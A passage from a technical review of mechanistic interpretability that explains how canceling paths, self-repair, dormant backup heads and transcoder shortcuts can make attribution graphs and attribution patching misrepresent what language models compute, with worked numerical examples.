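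Ablating A removes A's +5 contribution to the logit, but it also turns off B, which removes B's −5, so the logit stays the same. B is a counterweight, meaning it already opposes A in the intact model and opposes it less when A weakens. Ablating B alone would raise the logit by 5, and ablating A while holding B at its original value would lower it by 5.

Unsigned influence uses absolute values, so A and B each count as half of the logit's input. B's influence is 0.5. A's influence is 1.0, the sum of 0.5 directly and 1 × 0.5 through B. This is the highest possible score, even though ablating A does not change the logit.

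Ameisen and colleagues also give an alternative that sets negative weights to zero before normalizing. B's influence then falls to 0, and B drops out of the graph. Only the +5 edge from A to the logit remains, so a reader would expect ablating A to lower the logit by 5. A third option keeps the signs and divides by the sum of the absolute values, which gives A an influence of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

| Treatment of negative weights | Influence of A | Influence of B | Expected result of ablating A |
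|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 1.0 | 0.5 | no change, if the reader adds up both paths |
| Set to zero | 1.0 | 0 | drop of 5 |
| Signs kept | 0 | −0.5 | no change |

Absolute values keep the most information, but only if B survives pruning. Everything that reaches the logit through B also passes through A, so B can never outrank A, and a strict enough cutoff removes B first. The default node cutoff of 80% already removes B here, because the token embedding and A score 1.0 each and B scores 0.5, so the first two account for exactly 80% of the total. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, the result would depend on the other nodes. Later work such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same node threshold, along with the same 98% threshold for edges.

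Keeping the signs would bring back the error from causal discovery, because A would score 0 and disappear. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed contribution and then ranks features by its absolute value. If the signs are kept in the sum over paths, A's total is already 0, and taking the absolute value doesn't change it. However, the definition also refers to the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, which discards signs at the start, so the scores may be unsigned throughout.

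In the three-variable example, cancellation led the PC algorithm to delete the edge between X and Y. With unsigned influence, cancellation between nodes has the opposite result. The attribution graph keeps A and gives it the top score, although A's paths to the logit have no net effect. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the reader wants to know. A does push the logit up and activate B, so a description of the mechanism should include it. But A would be a bad choice of feature to ablate for someone who wants to change the answer.

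Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with the effects of ablating each feature on 20 prompts. Influence predicted these effects better than the direct edge to the output or the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to rank features in general, but a good average correlation can't rule out a case like A's.

### Cancellation inside an edge

Cancellation within a single edge is the closer match to causal discovery. An edge is a sum over the source feature's decoders and over every route through attention heads and the residual stream. The terms are added with their signs, so taking absolute values afterward can't recover what has canceled.

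Suppose that a cross-layer feature s in layer 1 has an activation of 1. Feature t in layer 6 reads the residual stream along some direction. The decoder of s for layer 2 writes +1 along that direction, and its decoder for layer 4 writes −1:

- edge from s to t = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0

Pruning removes this edge at any threshold. A feature in layer 3 that reads along the same direction receives +1 because it comes between the two writes, so the graph can show s affecting that feature but no direct edge from s to t.

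The zero is the correct total, since ablating s completely would not directly change t. But it doesn't show the two real contributions that cancel. Removing only the layer-2 write would leave a contribution of −1 from s to t, which a reader of the graph would have no reason to expect.

The type of transcoder can determine whether such a cancellation is visible. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes to only one layer, so a different feature would have to do the erasing in layer 4. The graph would then contain s, the erasing feature and t, with the same pattern of edges as A, B and the logit. A cross-layer transcoder can combine both writes in one feature, in which case the cancellation results in a missing edge.

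Attention routes can cancel too. Suppose two heads carry the output of s to t's position, one multiplying it by +2 and the other by −2 along the direction that t reads. If both have an attention weight of 0.5, their contributions are +1 and −1, which cancel. On another prompt, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.5, giving 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the edge would reappear. Comparing prompts can expose this kind of cancellation, much as data from a second population exposed the missing edge in the three-variable example. But it would not expose the cancellation between the two decoder writes if they reach t only through the residual stream, because both are proportional to the activation of s and cancel on every prompt.

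Unlike an investigator in causal discovery, a researcher with the weights can list the separate contributions to an edge. In the decoder example, their absolute values sum to 2 while the edge is 0, and a large gap between the two would be a warning of cancellation. The standard graph shows only the net weight. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* discards every edge whose absolute weight falls below a small threshold, so an edge with contributions of +1 and −0.999 could be discarded along with edges whose contributions are all small.

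Simplifying a graph after computing its edges can introduce further cancellations. *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in image generators, adds up each feature's contributions across the image positions where it is active, which reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. The total stays the same, but the paper warns that this step can hide cancellations between positions. Ameisen and colleagues face a similar risk when they group related features by hand, and they generally try to group features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

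### Features held at zero

A feature's inputs can also cancel so that the feature never activates. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" features make the model decline a question. They are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from its default input and −4 from the suppressing features. Its preactivation is −1 and its activation is zero, so the graph contains neither the feature nor the −4 edge that kept it inactive. Ablating the suppressing features would raise its preactivation to 3, and the model might decline to answer.

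Ablating a suppressing feature can have a large effect even if its score is low, whereas ablating A has no effect despite its top score.

This omission makes hallucinations harder to explain. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. An ordinary attribution graph for the false answer would show what promoted that title but not why the model failed to decline.

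Computing the inputs to an inactive feature is easy once a researcher knows which feature to examine. *DifFRACT* decomposes the preactivation instead of the activation, so its edges remain informative when the target is off. The difficulty is choosing among tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing prompts about known and unknown people and keeping only features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. That search would miss a feature with two suppressors if either alone could keep it inactive. With a default input of +3 and two suppressing inputs of −4, removing either suppressor still leaves −1. Testing every pair would find the feature, but 1,000 active features form 499,500 pairs.

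Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem either. To find connections that matter across a dataset, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight between two features by a measure of how often they are active together:

- average connection = fixed weight × (mean of source activation × target activation) / (mean of target activation)

If the source always turns the target off, the product of their activations is zero on every prompt. The average connection is therefore zero, however negative the fixed weight is. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on co-occurrence will miss such connections.

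### Near-cancellation in gradient-based patching

To measure a component's total effect on the output rather than graph its separate paths, researchers often use activation patching. They replace the component's activation on one prompt with its value on a contrasting prompt and measure how the output changes. Each component requires a separate run, and Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

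Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this shortcut can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, suppose a component's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true total. Exact cancellation would not cause a false negative here, because the true total would also be zero. The problem resembles a near-violation of causal faithfulness, except that the error comes from a linear approximation instead of a small sample.

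Their correction, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes the estimate. It then adds up the absolute values of the results and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose that the component above is in a 10-layer model and its indirect effect passes only through layer 6:

- Blocking layer 6 leaves the direct effect, 5.
- Blocking the component's own layer gives 0.
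- Blocking any of the other eight layers gives 0.05.
- Score = (5 + 0 + 8 × 0.05) / 9 = 0.6

The component now ranks much higher. Its score is close to the true total of 0.5 only by coincidence, and the same effects in a 36-layer model would give only 0.19. A component whose effects canceled exactly would also get a substantial score, as A does under unsigned influence. Kramár and colleagues accept such false positives because they use the scores only to decide which components to test with real activation patching.

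GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. The full method, AtP\*, adds a separate correction for attention. In one test on Pythia-12B, that correction brought most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop corrected three especially large false negatives among neurons. To check whether cancellation had caused them, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Two of the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, which is consistent with cancellation. The third was 0, so that neuron had no direct effect to cancel, although two indirect effects might have opposed each other.

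The correction helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the correction should help most when someone uses gradients to check one.

Later work treats near-cancellation as part of a wider problem with linear estimates. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) attribute most of the error to later layers responding nonlinearly to a change, and they add a second-order term to correct for it. They also divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate, and suggest flagging a component as unreliable when the ratio exceeds 0.3. Near-cancellation should trigger the flag because it makes the original estimate small. In the example above, a missing term of 0.45 and an estimate of 0.05 would give a ratio of 9.

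When Llama-3.1-8B had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error on the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Zhang and Wang describe AtP\* as a local fix that misses the effect of later layers. This description fits AtP\*'s attention correction better than it fits GradDrop, which blocks whole layers. Their main comparison does not include AtP\*.

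Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measure some components exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. On a single prompt, they shift all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in a small sample and use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. This reduced the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. However, it is unlikely to correct the estimate for a component whose effects nearly cancel, because components with small estimates aren't prioritized for measurement and the median is a poor guide to an unusual error. Over many prompts, the method can learn which components tend to have large errors, but this helps with near-cancellation only if the same components nearly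 cancel across prompts.

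## Evidence of cancellation and backup inside trained language models

Researchers have repeatedly found self-repair in language models, meaning that a model's behavior partly survives the removal of an important component because other components change what they contribute. This happens even though training usually rewards a model only for predicting text with all its parts in place. Andersen argued that evolution favors organisms whose parts offset each other, and one might expect the same of language models because training also selects among possible designs. The analogy is limited, though, because natural selection rewards organisms for surviving disturbances.

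### How researchers found self-repair

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated them in a 2023 paper, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more. Two "negative name movers", which lower the right name's score, also lowered it less. Callum McDougall and colleagues later explained one of these, head 7 in layer 10 (written 10.7), as copy suppression. The head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers are ablated and "Mary" becomes less likely.

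In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They compared each layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit with its total effect, which they measured by activation patching. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because patching a layer also disrupts the input to later layers.

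In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18. The attention heads in layer 20 then contributed more, and several late MLP layers that had suppressed the predicted token suppressed it less. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training had never required the model to compensate for missing parts.

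In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Ablating a head sometimes improved the model's prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

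Some of this repair comes from normalization alone. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a helpful head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later components to react to it:

- change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

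If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that erase part of a head's contribution and erase less when the head is removed. These neurons differed between prompts.

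### Weakening a signal by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was responding all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore weakened a signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

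They set the core's activation according to a dose, λ. If a is a core neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the twin and m the average of the two:

- activation at dose λ = m + λ × (a − a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the twin. If the neuron's original value a is 3 and its value from the twin a′ is 1, a dose of λ sets its activation to 2 + λ. Setting this neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal by more than the twin's value would.

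At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later component. They replaced its activation with the one from the twin prompt, where they had dosed the core in the same way, and recorded how much the margin for the correct verdict fell. The results roughly followed a straight line:

- E = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. The neuron therefore contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. A researcher who measured only the rise in an ablation study might conclude that the neuron had started to help, when most of the change was a reduction in its opposition.

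The core could influence 81 of the components examined. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. To test the lines, the researchers fitted them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that these components respond smoothly instead of switching on at some point. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because a quadratic curve predicted the same points better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

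The pattern also appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so it seems to arise during pretraining. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favor an explanation called iterative inference, in which each layer refines the prediction it receives from earlier layers. If this is right, training wouldn't have to prepare a model for ablation, because the strength of a signal already varies from prompt to prompt, and later layers that correct for this variation would also correct for an ablation.

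These results don't show how common counterweights are. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and tested one task at one token position. They cite Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the total contribution against the predicted token was typically seven times the total in its favor. Opposition therefore seems widespread, but path cancellation also requires the opposing components to respond to the supporting ones.

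### Heads that matter only after others are gone

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead describe self-repair as the activation of dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the eight known backups alone lowered it by 0.30. But ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

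To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and scored the head by how much its effect on the model's output grew. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, where chance is 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, while the best attribution score from the intact model, GradDrop, reached 0.665. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads. The ranking still included many heads not known to be backups, with only four known backups in its top eight.

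Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on an intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simplified version of their example has a primary component q, a backup b and an irrelevant component n, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when ablated:

- logit = 5 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

When q is 1, the logit is 5 whatever the value of b, so ablating b has no effect and the gradient for b is 5 × (1 − q) = 0. Ablating n also has no effect, and its gradient is also 0, because n does not appear in the equation. Both components have an activation of 1, so any score based only on activation, gradient and single ablation must be the same for both. When q is 0, however, the logit is 5b and depends only on b.

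The proof covers only those three measurements, and the backups could be found in the intact model using other measurements. Ranking heads by how closely their activity varied with the name movers' activity gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96, but this method requires knowing what the backups do.

The evidence for dormancy is also weaker in models other than GPT-2 small, where nobody has labeled the backups. In eight such models, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads that continue repeated sequences, together with ten more heads chosen by each method. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by their own method did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads, while removing those GradDrop chose from the intact model did 6.9 times as much. If the most important backups in these models were dormant,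 GradDrop should have missed them.

### Two readings of the same heads

Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on GPT-2 small as well. They dosed two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The ten heads included six of the eight that Gong and colleagues count as backups:

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Reliably different from zero? |
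|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the "backup" in earlier studies was the release of a response already present in the intact model. Their figures support this for four of the six backups. Head 10.6 barely responded to the doses, yet Gong and colleagues use it as their main example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 after they removed the name movers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in two and left the third free to respond. With different reference values, all ten heads followed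 the law.

Both labels also claim too much. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers weaken. A head that goes from +0.07 to +0.21 has a negative slope but helps throughout, so it never acts against the name movers. On the other side, the eight "dormant" backups already added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. Gong and colleagues report the direct contributions of three groups of heads:

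| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to the backup heads, but by these figures the backups supplied only about half of it. The rest came from heads that had opposed the right name on balance, including 10.7 and the other negative name mover. GPT-2 small therefore seems to use both kinds of self-repair on this task, in similar amounts. Together, the changes offset about 90% of the loss, which resembles the near-violation in the three-variable example with b = −0.9, where a direct effect of −0.9 left a total effect of only 0.1.

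### Telling cancellation from redundancy

Neither paper relates its findings to causal faithfulness, but a counterweight fits the definition of path cancellation used in causal discovery. The name movers raise the score of "Mary" directly and lower it through head 10.7, so two paths from the same cause offset each other.

Redundancy occurs when separate causes could each produce the same effect. Mueller distinguishes two forms. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

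Overdetermination can hide a cause on one prompt without violating causal faithfulness across many prompts. Suppose two components are each active on a random half of prompts, independently of each other, and either is enough to produce an output. The output then occurs every time the first component is active but only half the time when it isn't, so its dependence on that component is easy to see across prompts.

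Preemption is less clear-cut because its two routes can also cancel. In the equation from Gong and colleagues, the primary component adds 5 to the logit and also prevents the backup from adding 5. With b fixed at 1, changing q from 0 to 1 therefore has no total effect. A dormant backup is redundant as a component, but it can still hide the primary's effect, just as path cancellation does. A counterweight differs from a dormant backup in that it visibly opposes the primary in the intact model.

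An experiment can separate the three cases. Suppose that component A would change a logit by 5 on its own and that B is the other component:

| Role of B | Intact | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its intact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight: subtracts 5 while A is active | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Dormant backup: adds 5 only when A is gone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
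| Overdetermination: either A or B is enough | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Removing A alone leaves the logit unchanged in all three cases. Removing B raises the logit only if B is a counterweight. Removing A while holding B at its intact value distinguishes the other two cases, because the logit falls if B is a dormant backup but not if the output is overdetermined. Gong and colleagues ran this last test on the eight backups as a group, and the margin fell by a further 0.57, so at least some of the backups' help was a response to the removal.

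Real heads can combine these roles, so it also helps to weaken A gradually. A counterweight's contribution should start below zero and rise steadily, while a dormant backup's should stay at zero until A is weak enough. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the damage from also ablating a backup. The damage rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is nearly linear and starts above zero, which fits a response already present in the intact model better than one that switches on. But the figures are averages over eight heads, and heads that switch on at different points could also produce a nearly linear average.

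The decisive experiment would be to weaken all three name movers in small steps and plot each later head separately. Ahmad and colleagues plotted the heads separately but gradually weakened only two name movers. Gong and colleagues weakened all three but averaged the backup heads together. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with no response in the intact model could activate after an ablation.

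Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where similar causes usually add up instead. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found something close to it in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections both by corrupting them during a normal run and by restoring them during a corrupted run. If either of two connections is enough, corrupting one does little, but restoring one brings the behavior back. They found groups of connections with this pattern, mostly from components with the same function. A dormant backup should not show up this way, because it is inactive in the normal run and restoring its value from that run would leave it inactive.

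Components that counteract others also make it risky to assume that the first node in a chain of arrows affects the last. Mueller cites a condition from Joseph Halpern that guarantees C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B. Every route from A to C must pass through B, and A must be able to produce every value that B can take. The path from the name movers through head 10.7 to the output doesn't meet this condition, because the name movers also affect the output directly. Mueller expects single neurons, heads and features to meet it rarely. The whole residual stream could serve as B, but it is too coarse to interpret.

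### From heads and neurons to transcoder features

These experiments measured attention heads, neurons, fixed directions in a model's weights or whole layers. No published test seems to have measured the same effects in transcoder features. An attribution graph could contain the same kinds of cancellation, but the local replacement model would treat them differently depending on where they occur.

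Ahmad and colleagues compared the size of each slope with the head's weights for the ten heads in GPT-2 small. Slopes were larger where the name movers' output aligned with the head's query weights, which help determine where it attends (rank correlation of 0.82). They found no such relationship for the weights that determine which positions attract attention or what information the head copies. These results suggest that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend, though the sample is only ten heads.

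The local replacement model freezes attention patterns and normalization. If a researcher suppressed the features that lead to "Mary", head 10.7 would attend to the name as much as before, although in the original model it would attend to the name less. The frozen normalization would also keep the remaining contributions from growing. The local replacement model should therefore predict a larger drop in the score of "Mary" than would occur in the original model.

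Counterweights among MLP neurons, like those in the true-or-false task, could appear in an attribution graph as features with negative edges to the output, if the transcoder learned them as separate features and pruning did not remove them. These features could still respond to changes in earlier features. A dormant backup would be missing from the graph because it is inactive, even if the transcoder had learned it perfectly.

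## Matching the outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can misrepresent a language model even when the model has no canceling paths or dormant backups. Training rewards a transcoder for accurate predictions and few active features, and sometimes it best achieves both by reaching the right output through steps that the model doesn't take. The clearest demonstrations come from two networks so small that researchers knew the correct mechanism in advance.

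### A point that only the transcoder memorized

Olah used a network that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. It needs two neurons per number:

- yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training inputs, each xᵢ had a fixed chance of taking a random value between −1 and 1, and was otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the network's own neurons, with one feature for positive values of each xᵢ and one for negative values.

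Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network does nothing special at p, but the transcoder learned an extra feature that activated at p and wrote p to the output. Its features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ shifted so that they stayed off at p.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Copying the network's method takes three active features at p, while a memorizing feature does the job alone. With p making up 5% of inputs, that saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. A simplified version, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, has these features:

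- Memorizing feature: m = ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5), which adds m to each of y₁, y₂ and y₃
- Shifted feature for x₁: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching features for x₂ and x₃

At p, m is ReLU(6 − 5) = 1 and the shifted features are zero, so the output is correct. The shifted feature is also correct when x₁ is positive and the other two are zero. But if x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, the shifted feature gives 0.2 instead of 0.7. Such errors on rare inputs add less to the training loss than using fewer features on a common input saves. Memorization therefore requires both a repeated point and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorization depended on their product.

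The transcoder also misrepresents which inputs cause which outputs. Suppose x₁ drops from 1 to 0.5 and the rest of p stays the same. The network's first three outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 1, 1). In the simplified transcoder, m falls to ReLU(5 − 5) = 0, the shifted features stay off, and all three outputs become zero. An attribution based on this transcoder would incorrectly identify x₁ as a cause of y₂ and y₃.

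Language models probably memorize some of their training text, and a good transcoder should have features for that memorization. But a memorizing feature looks the same in an attribution graph whether the model memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the simplified transcoder's Jacobian, all nine entries are 2.

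Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here they sum to 3 × (1 − 2)² + 6 × (0 − 2)² = 27, so the memorizing feature incurs a large penalty even though its output at p is perfect. For a real layer, the table has millions of entries. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which takes little compute and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant.

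In the absolute-value problem, this removed the memorizing feature, though the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly shifted. Olah presents the result as a sign that progress is possible rather than a finished solution. One worry is that a transcoder could avoid most of the penalty on activations by using features that are steep but barely active. At x = 1, for example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 but an activation of only 0.01, so a penalty proportional to activation would be very small. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features.

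A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's might not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian should have one strong direction for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the weak directions would be copying a side effect of superposition.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match in a real model, using a similarity score from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues' *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. The score is 1 when two Jacobians are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. A transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The features that closely copy single neurons reached that score alone, while the rest reached only about 0.05.

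Superposition should keep even a good transcoder's score below 1, and Olah doesn't estimate by how much, so a score of 0.3 does not prove that the mechanism is wrong. The gap between the two groups of features is more worrying, because researchers adopted transcoders to find concepts that no single neuron represents, and the features that might represent such concepts match the model's slopes worst.

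Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where they selected 87 transcoder features that write to the part of the residual stream involved in sums. They conclude that the 24 features least like neurons are probably artifacts of training, because removing them had no noticeable effect. Their other results make this less certain:

| Features removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
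| None | 94.3% |
| 24 less neuron-like features | no noticeable change |
| 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 features had a large effect once the other 63 had been removed. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern, so the lack of effect from removing the 24 alone is only weak evidence that they do nothing.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a network whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The vectors a transcoder learned were 52.6% more similar to the known vectors than the ones a sparse autoencoder learned. But this figure only compares the two methods, and a network that is sparse by design should suit any sparse method.

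### Two steps become one

The absolute-value network has only one layer. In a network with several layers, a cross-layer transcoder can also skip entire steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with the hand-built network that outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The network checks each pair in its first layer and combines the results in its second.

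Their transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight of its 32 first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight formed the lookup table for the answer 1. The other four detected that a pair agreed and set the corresponding first-layer outputs to zero.

A per-layer transcoder was just as accurate but could not take this shortcut, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, the outputs of the first-layer neurons, as the real second-layer neuron does.

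An attribution graph built from the cross-layer transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to the four lookup features and from those features directly to the answer. It would have no node for the second-layer neuron, although removing that neuron from the real network destroys the answer.

### Why skipping steps is cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty need not favor the real steps, even though shallow networks often need far more units than deep ones to compute the same function. This is because the penalty applies to active features, and an active feature can write to additional layers with little increase in the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, N decoders of length 1 have a joint length of √N, whereas N separate features with one such decoder each would have a total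 length of N.

The tanh function makes the shortcut cheaper still, because it levels off. If the constant c times the activation is 1 and every decoder has length 1, the penalties, in units of λ, are:

| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to nine layers | tanh(3) = 0.995 |
| Nine features that each write to one layer | 9 × tanh(1) = 6.9 |

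Transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features, like those of Zhuo and colleagues, have no such penalty, so their training objective doesn't penalize the extra decoders.

The total number of features limits how large a lookup table can be. With two pairs of inputs, four combinations give the answer 1, but with ten pairs 1,024 do, and with 20 pairs about a million. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be impossible in larger problems, which would force the transcoder to learn intermediate steps. The danger is probably greatest when a model handles a few common cases, as in Olah's example of the repeated point.

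### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps, their activity should shift toward early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoder, which they trained jointly across layers to make the comparison fair, had a similar number in every layer.

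They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and measured each layer's share of the positive contribution to the top prediction. With a per-layer transcoder, the running total grew roughly evenly with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

These results fit the theory but don't confirm it. The two Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so they may differ in more than architecture. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, but a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a repeated concept once, at the earliest layer where it appears. That would also move activity toward early layers, even if the transcoder never skipped a real step.

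Comparing outputs doesn't show which kind of transcoder is right either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly as replacements for the MLPs in an image model. The paper used cross-layer transcoders because only they show contributions from one layer to another, which are the contributions in dispute here. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to how GPT-2 computes which of two numbers is greater, and found differences from the circuit earlier researchers described.

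### Two explanations of one license

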